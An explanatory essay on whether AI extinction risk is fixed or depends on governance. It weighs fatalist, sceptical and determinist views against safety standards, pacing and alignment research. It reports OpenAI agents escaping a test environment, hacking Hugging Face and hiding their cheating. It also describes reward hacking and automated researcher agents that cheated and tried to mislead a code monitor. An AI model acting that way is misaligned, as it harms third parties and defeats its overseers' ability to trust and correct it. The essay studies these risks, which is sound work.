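# Is human extinction from AI a fixed risk, or does it depend on governance? Safety standards, alignment research and pacing agreements

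## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean the death of every human because of advanced AI, either because AI systems act on their own or because people use them to kill. The worry is not new, but it reached mainstream debate in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then echoed him, according to Martin's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

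Some people who take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously speak of it as a fixed chance, like a roll of dice. Others think the risk depends on what people do, a view that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If the risk is fixed, safety laws and treaties cannot reduce it, and the only decision left is whether to build the technology. If it depends on what people do, it is worth asking which measures change it, in which direction and by how much.

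### Extinction, loss of control and lesser catastrophes

Public debate tends to conflate several outcomes. Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, by its own action or through human misuse. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It may lead to extinction or to something less severe, and extinction could also happen while someone fully controls the system and uses it to kill.

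In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were cheating on their assigned tasks and concealed it. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". That fairly describes those agents on those days, but it is weaker than loss of control in the sense above, because OpenAI could still stop its models. It did so in September, when it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after a separate incident, Business Standard reported.

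Many possible catastrophes fall short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that takes down a country's hospitals or an engineered epidemic that kills millions. A policy can reduce one kind of risk without reducing another. For instance, screening synthetic DNA orders would make an epidemic less likely but would do little about an AI system that resists being switched off. Evidence that a rule prevents accidents is therefore only indirect evidence that it prevents extinction.

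Advanced AI might kill everyone in two kinds of scenario. In the first, a developer trains a system that ends up with aims somewhat different from the intended ones, and the system is so capable that its overseers either miss the difference or cannot correct it. It then pursues those aims at human expense, taking resources that people need to live or removing the people who might shut it down. Patients direct surgeons and ministers direct generals because they have ways to check what the more expert party is doing, so Martin seems too quick to argue that once models are more capable than the humans who train them, people have lost the ability to impose their will "by definition". Whether such checks can exist for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, is an open question. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a system designed to follow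 instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. In the second kind of scenario, the system follows the instructions of someone who wants a weapon, usually a biological one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help in building biological weapons. A pathogen would have to reach every isolated population to end the species, so misuse could do enormous harm and still fall well short of extinction.

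### Why one headline number is not enough

Conditional risk is the probability of extinction given that a particular policy or agreement is in force. The single percentages that people quote in interviews are something else: averages over all the policies the speaker thinks might come about, each weighted by how likely the speaker thinks it is. With one possible agreement, the arithmetic is

headline risk = (chance of agreement × risk with it) + (chance of no agreement × risk without it).

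Suppose three forecasters each put the chance that the leading countries sign some agreement on AI at 25% and the overall chance of extinction at 15%. The numbers here are invented.

| Belief about the agreement | Risk with it | Risk without it | Headline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps a great deal | 6% | 18% | 15% |
| It makes no difference | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| It backfires, because careful developers slow down and careless ones take the lead | 24% | 12% | 15% |

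The three agree on the headline and disagree completely about whether to sign. Nobody could work out from "15%" which of them was speaking.

Two people can also quote very different probabilities but agree on every technical point and differ only in how much they expect of governments. If the first forecaster's estimate of the chance of an agreement rose from one in four to three in four, and their views about AI stayed the same, their headline probability would fall from 15% to 9%.

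The effect of an agreement is the difference in risk between two worlds that are alike except for the agreement and its consequences. Comparing the two conditional risks does not fully isolate this effect, because worlds with and without an agreement may differ in other ways. Governments might sign a strict agreement only after a frightening accident, in a world where AI was already proving hard to control. The risk in worlds with an agreement would then look high even if the agreement was helping. Or the governments that sign might be cautious ones that also take other precautions, which would make the agreement look more effective than it was.

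The fixed-odds view is the claim that the risk of extinction is about the same under every policy people could realistically adopt. This is compatible with a risk of 1% or 90%. Someone can be very pessimistic and still think governance makes a large difference. It is also possible to accept that choices matter but doubt that careful work by the AI companies would make the risk small, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz does in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

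### Three levers, and the vocabulary around them

Most proposals for lowering the risk focus on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest examples. The proposals rely on safety standards, alignment research and pacing agreements.

Safety standards are shared written requirements that a developer must meet, with some way of judging whether it has. Alignment research looks for ways to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A halt stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. These measures depend on one another, since slowing down achieves little unless researchers use the time, and without a standard it is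 hard to tell whether they have used it well enough to go on.

Definitions of alignment vary. The Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, defines it as making systems behave in line with "human values and intent". These can conflict, since a system that helps a murderer follows its user's intent but violates almost everyone's values. If alignment means following intent, it addresses the risk of a system acting against human control, and developers need separate safeguards against misuse.

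Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, is a term used even more loosely. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Business Standard applies it to AI systems that help to build their successors, potentially with less human involvement. This broader process is already under way, but no company has yet shown the narrower version, which can be called "full" recursive self-improvement. Both versions raise concern about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The time available for safety work at each step then shrinks unless that work speeds up as well.

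### The field in December 2026

The three leading US companies all released new flagship models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the companies' announcements, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon on 10 and 18 November.

Which of them leads depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent scorecard, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. On 19 November Zvi put GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind Fable on that index and Neon one point behind Astra. He put Astra level with Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmarks. A week later, in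 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, though they judged it bad at software engineering. The previous generation was just as close, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

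High scores on these indexes do not yet mean that a model can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

Amodei said on 30 November that the gap between US companies is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. This is a chief executive's own estimate, which he gave to explain why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a substantial concession. Smaller gaps make that concession look larger. The published scores are at least consistent with what he said about the US companies.

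Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from late 2026. Epoch counts from public release, but US companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months as a personal estimate. It also puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could no longer follow closely behind US work, for instance by training their models on the outputs of American ones. That longer figure relies on a calculation by the think tank IFP. The top US companies have access to roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capability keeps growing with computing power as it has in the past. The shorter gap is better supported. In *Why the US May Never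 Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian wrote in December that benchmarks of general capability always show China months behind, however often people describe it as catching up.

The best evidence on how much AI research is now done by AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AI companies don't pay METR for this work, but they give it access to their models and free use of them. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, with a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential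 RSI in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. These self-reports are hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. Employees may be overestimating, or much of the speed of research may depend on things other than how fast each person works. The newest models had also been in use for only a small part of the year that METR measured. Human researchers still direct the process. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised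 METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR still said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher model by March 2028.

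## Arguments that the outcome is fixed, and arguments that it depends on choices

People who call extinction risk from AI fixed can mean that disaster is certain, that safety is certain, or that nobody can steer the technology. Few of the best-known writers in this debate hold the view their critics attribute to them, so it helps to spell out what would have to be true for each claim to be right.

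"Determinism" is a confusing word here, because *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* uses it to mean only "if x, then y", where outcome y is inevitable once people do x. By that definition, someone who thinks that jumping off a high bridge is always fatal is a determinist, but not a fatalist, because they can choose not to jump. A fatalist about extinction must also believe either that x is unavoidable or that y will happen with or without x.

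### Disaster whatever anyone does

A fatalist argument for extinction needs two premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever laws or agreements other people make.
2. Whoever builds it will lose control of it, however careful they are, and everyone will then die.

If both are true, everyone will die and no policy can prevent it.

Some readers think Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human extinction from AI is inevitable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book in Reason, says they believe that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone.

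The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). Yudkowsky compares the inevitability of this outcome to the laws of physics. The claim is extremely strong but conditional, because it leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence.

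*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, says the technology will, "with high probability", kill everyone "if we proceed on the current trajectory". It also says humanity should build superintelligence someday, after massively improving its understanding. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, meaning the outcome to expect unless somebody changes something.

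Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the first premise and accept the second only for current methods. They think policy matters enormously, so their institute proposes a treaty to halt the work. Their book's last chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope", but the reviewers in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, at the University of Texas, were less hopeful.

The second premise is also open to doubt. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If any of these has a favourable answer, humanity might survive building superintelligence. The third question also matters for policy, since an early accident might frighten governments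 into acting before the most dangerous systems exist.

### No disaster whatever anyone does

The optimistic version of the fixed-odds view, that extinction risk is close to zero under every policy, needs equally strong premises. Either AI able to kill everyone must be impossible, or such AI must turn out to be harmless no matter how reckless its developers or malicious its users are. If either premise were true, safety rules would have downsides without reducing extinction risk.

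Reason's headline sounds like a claim that extinction cannot happen, but the review argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to prove their case. It calls their evidence "a daisy chain of thought experiments, unexamined premises" and a sleight of hand with language. Even if that criticism is fair, it does not show that extinction cannot happen. Another critic, Ben Goertzel, had a company that was already trying to build human-level AI when Yudkowsky visited in 2000 to urge caution. His *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* disputes the claim that everyone dies, but someone can dispute that and still think that everyone might.

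The limits are clearest in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a minor opinion piece. Its writer concedes that an AI could consume the Earth. He also expects something smarter to replace today's humanity eventually, and he welcomes these successors as his grandchildren. His optimism therefore rests partly on a different view of which outcomes are good.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be transformative but slow to spread, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

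Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that a capable system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage, because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception.

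Narayanan and Kapoor still think policy matters, and they explicitly reject technological determinism. They point out that companies in meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their carelessness. For AI they want resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks. In slides that summarise the essay, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

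"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that some policies would increase the danger. It mainly criticises nonproliferation, which uses measures such as licences and export controls to limit who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that this concentrates the technology in a few companies, so that one flaw or one stolen model can do damage everywhere. The paper acknowledges that the openness it prefers has the opposite weakness, because open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could let a superintelligence out of control if it is not. Both concerns imply that the risk depends on policy.

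The essay also has two other limits that matter for extinction risk: it leaves out military AI, and it does not try to look beyond the stage of advanced AI it describes. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, rejects the essay's thesis that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls these predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The prediction about persuasion matters more for extinction risk, because human oversight is a weaker safeguard if an AI system can persuade its overseers.

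The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in 2026 gives some support to each side. The agents' misbehaviour came to light during testing, before anyone had trusted them with important decisions, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But by then the agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Nobody can steer technology

The most confident statement of technological determinism comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Their argument has three premises:

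1. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, someone soon invents it.
2. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that can fully replace human workers offers such advantages.

They conclude that such AI is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed the general idea in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) replies that technology happens because people make it happen.

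The evidence for the first premise is mostly a list of simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues add that the Spanish and the Aztecs had both developed irrigation, currency and standing armies, although their populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

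Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but never built carts. The Romans had a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but thinks societies have real freedom over which to pursue first. For instance, governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

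The order in which technologies arrive may affect the risk of extinction more than whether they arrive at all. If researchers learn to read a model's reasoning before anyone builds superintelligence, the people who build it will be in a better position than if superintelligence comes first, even if both inventions are certain to happen eventually.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, since Barnett and colleagues have to explain why people have held some technologies back. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that one generation of restraint proves little. Drago objects that this reasoning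 makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any technology that people give up can be dismissed as not decisive enough. The objection is fair about the historical argument, but the premise can still be tested as a forecast about AI. It would be wrong if the leading countries agreed not to build superintelligence and kept to that agreement for decades.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor example for arguing that the risk of extinction is fixed. Their invention may well have been inevitable once physicists understood fission, but that did not settle how much harm they would do. No government has used one in war since 1945, and the danger has depended on who has them, how they guard them and what they have agreed with their rivals.

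People in the industry most readily argue for inevitability by pointing to competition, saying that if one company or country holds back, another will take its place, so holding back achieves nothing. Borretti answers in *On Inevitability* that the race has surprisingly few competitors. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, whereas only the United States and China are seriously competing at the frontier of AI. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Having few competitors makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but two determined rivals are enough for a race. In *AI is not inevitable* (2025), the AI researcher David Krueger goes further and calls his new nonprofit, Evitable, "a bold bet that society will reject AI". The bet is worth making if the odds are uncertain, but it isn't evidence of how likely society is to reject AI.

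The competition argument also does not show that the outcome is fixed. Even if no developer can change it alone, developers might be able to change it together, or a government might be able to change it for all of them. Suppose that five developers each build a superintelligence, each with an independent chance *p* of causing extinction. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 18.5% for an invented *p* of 4%. Replacing one developer with an equally careful rival changes nothing, but a rule that binds all five and cuts *p* to 2% lowers the total to about 9.6%, with the same number of superintelligent systems. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures would probably not be independent. At the other extreme, if all five shared exactly the same flaws, the rule would still cut the total risk from 4% to 2%.

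Barnett and his co-founders argue that full automation is inevitable and think it will be good for people, but they do not claim that extinction risk is fixed. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, shares much of their determinism but points out that they argue for inevitability at length and give the benefits only "a paragraph and a half". Inevitable automation would mean a fixed risk only if the danger were the same no matter who builds the technology, how they build it or when they finish. Barnett and his co-founders even concede that delay and regulation may be possible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project go much further: they believe people cannot prevent superintelligence, but they want to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

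### Amodei against the dice, and Zvi against Amodei

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) agrees with the determinists that powerful AI is coming, and calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". But he rejects the inference that the danger is out of human hands. In a November 2026 essay, he recalls that when he entered the field in 2014, some people imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thought this was fundamentally wrong, and decided that how people build AI matters as well as whether they do.

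Amodei treats misuse and loss of control separately. He argues that whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI should be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. He does not think anyone can reduce the risks to zero, but he thinks that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

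Zvi complains that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". Zvi agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by messing up, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he cannot find an explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build far more capable AI safely. Amodei also doesn't explain why he expects to notice if it can't. The second omission is more serious, because Amodei says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. That promise gives little protection if the evidence arrives too late or is too easy to explain away.

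Zvi also thinks Amodei has to take this position, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. The company builds frontier models partly to show that responsible practices are possible and to push rivals to copy them. If even the best practices are woefully inadequate, as Zvi believes, then Anthropic is speeding up the AI race while promoting a standard that will not protect anyone. Amodei's motive for holding this position is a good reason to ask him for more than an assertion, though it doesn't make the position false.

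Almost everyone discussed here accepts that choices affect the risk. Whether good choices would make it very small depends on how difficult the problem is. If it is difficult enough, good choices could reduce the risk and still leave it high.

Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi would like him to say whether an indefinite pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. His answer would show how much he opposes a pause because he distrusts other governments, and how much because he is confident that his own approach will work.

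### The difficulty of alignment, and exposure to it

Dice are also a poor model of AI risk because studying a die does not reveal how it will land, while research can reveal a good deal about whether a method for aligning AI works. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, so without intervention the true odds were either 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the question. The 2% reflected the limits of what astronomers knew. The uncertainty in a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, comes mostly from events that have not happened yet.

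Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. The comparison is useful, but an asteroid arrives unless someone deflects it, whereas superintelligence arrives only if someone builds it. The difficulty of alignment may be a fact that nobody can change and nobody yet knows. Whether people expose themselves to that difficulty, and with how much preparation, is still up to them. In symbols,

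risk under a policy = Σ (chance of each level of difficulty × risk at that level under the policy).

A policy that leaves the first factor exactly as it is can still reduce the total by changing the second.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work would prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers and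 should not build one.

The scenarios differ in which kinds of action make a difference:

| How hard alignment is | Careful building | A halt | No special effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (optimistic) | Adds little, because catastrophic failures are already unlikely | Delays the benefits and prevents few alignment failures | Probably no alignment catastrophe |
| Hard but solvable (intermediate) | Can decide the outcome, if the work is good enough and finishes in time | Helps if researchers use the time well | Catastrophe is plausible |
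| Practically unsolvable (pessimistic) | Fails, and may create false confidence | Prevents catastrophe for as long as it holds | Catastrophe, once someone builds a capable enough system |

Policy comes close to being irrelevant only if alignment is easy, and even then people could misuse AI. Anthropic lists intentional misuse among the main remaining risks of its optimistic scenario. If alignment is unsolvable, building AI carefully doesn't help, and the outcome depends on whether development is halted. The risk is therefore fixed and high only if alignment is unsolvable and nobody can stop superintelligence from being built. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to arguing that alignment is unsolvable, but they think superintelligence can be stopped. Barnett and his co-founders argue roughly that it can't be stopped, but they show no sign of believing that alignment is unsolvable.

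The table also shows that Amodei and Zvi disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei's confidence in careful building makes sense if alignment is hard but solvable at a speed that companies could realistically accept. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response could be to put collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, since they think people could eventually build superintelligence safely. Someone who shares all of Amodei's values could reach Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion just by thinking that alignment is somewhat harder than he does.

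The difficulty of alignment depends at least partly on human choices, because it varies with the method used to build a system. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to systems built with something like current techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with them about most other things, also think that some designs are more prone to misalignment than others. They warn especially against using reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period. One AI system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. If safer designs exist, choosing them would make alignment easier, although competition may favour whichever design reaches high capability first.

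Nobody knows which scenario is the real one, and good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It compared the problem to chess, where a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Similarly, a test that reliably catches misbehaviour in models less capable than its testers may fail on more capable ones. The company concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

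That principle is hard to follow while training frontier models. Anthropic says it works at the frontier because some safety problems may appear only in highly capable systems, and some safety techniques work only on large models. This is a good reason if alignment is hard but solvable. If alignment is unsolvable, each new model brings the danger closer. Anthropic described its approach as a portfolio covering many scenarios. That description fits its research projects but not the decision to train the next model, because the company must either train it or not.

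### Fatalism that fulfils itself

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Legislators who think nothing will help will not spend political effort on safety laws, and researchers who think alignment is hopeless will work on something else. If the head of each company expects its rivals to build superintelligence regardless, each has a reason to build it first, and the prediction comes true because they all acted on it.

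Drago makes a related charge against Mechanize, whose founders end their essay on inevitability by saying they are hiring software engineers. He argues that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to do anything to bring it about. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and his co-founders think the outcome is fixed but its timing is not, and they want it to happen sooner. But if a company can speed up full automation by hiring engineers, regulation can presumably delay it.

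A belief can have bad effects and still be true. Calling fatalism self-fulfilling assumes that people's actions affect the outcome, which fatalists deny. Pessimism about an asteroid does not change its course, though it might discourage people from trying to deflect it. To show that fatalism about AI is false, a critic has to identify an action that would change the risk, such as a halt or a better method of inspection.

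Pessimism can also make people safer. If alignment is unsolvable, a widespread belief that superintelligence would kill everyone might stop anyone from building it. MIRI's leaders hope for this effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they think the public may be ready to rise up against AI if someone presents the case clearly and without ambivalence. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone has to say what is happening "and then see how the world responds". Such a warning succeeds if it prevents the outcome it predicts. Confidence can make people less safe, because developers who are sure that everything will be fine have less reason to check.

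Amodei's charge also applies to some of his own language. He calls the arrival of powerful AI inevitable and a pause infeasible. In calling a pause infeasible, he is predicting what governments and rival companies will choose, which depends partly on what they expect from one another. The prediction becomes more likely to come true as more of them believe it, and as chief executive of a leading developer, he influences what they believe. He may still be right, because neither he nor the US government decides what China does.

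## Alignment research: what extra time could buy

The best-known early proposal to slow AI development and use the time for safety was an open letter from March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute said in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that it was not calling for a ban on other AI research or on products already in use. According to MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023), the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

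No leading developer stopped on those terms. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute counted more than 30,000 signatures and pointed to political developments. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute had an interest in crediting its own letter with these developments, and the success of ChatGPT would probably have drawn politicians' attention anyway.

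In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers could not learn much about those problems from them. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint, he wants companies to spend the time on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing, and more careful day-to-day operations.

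Amodei's objection is a little unfair to the letter, which proposed that developers and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols. They didn't need powerful models for that. In September 2026, Amodei was still asking companies to agree on common safety standards. His objection is stronger against a 2023 pause for alignment experiments, and recent experiments give some idea of what has changed since.

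### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, a year's delay could allow much more research than humans could do in a year. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do such research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

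For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and an automated monitor checked their code before each run.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

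share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

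For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

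Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

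A further test more directly addressed whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one, which is the problem that matters for superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

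These results are good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet or that appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

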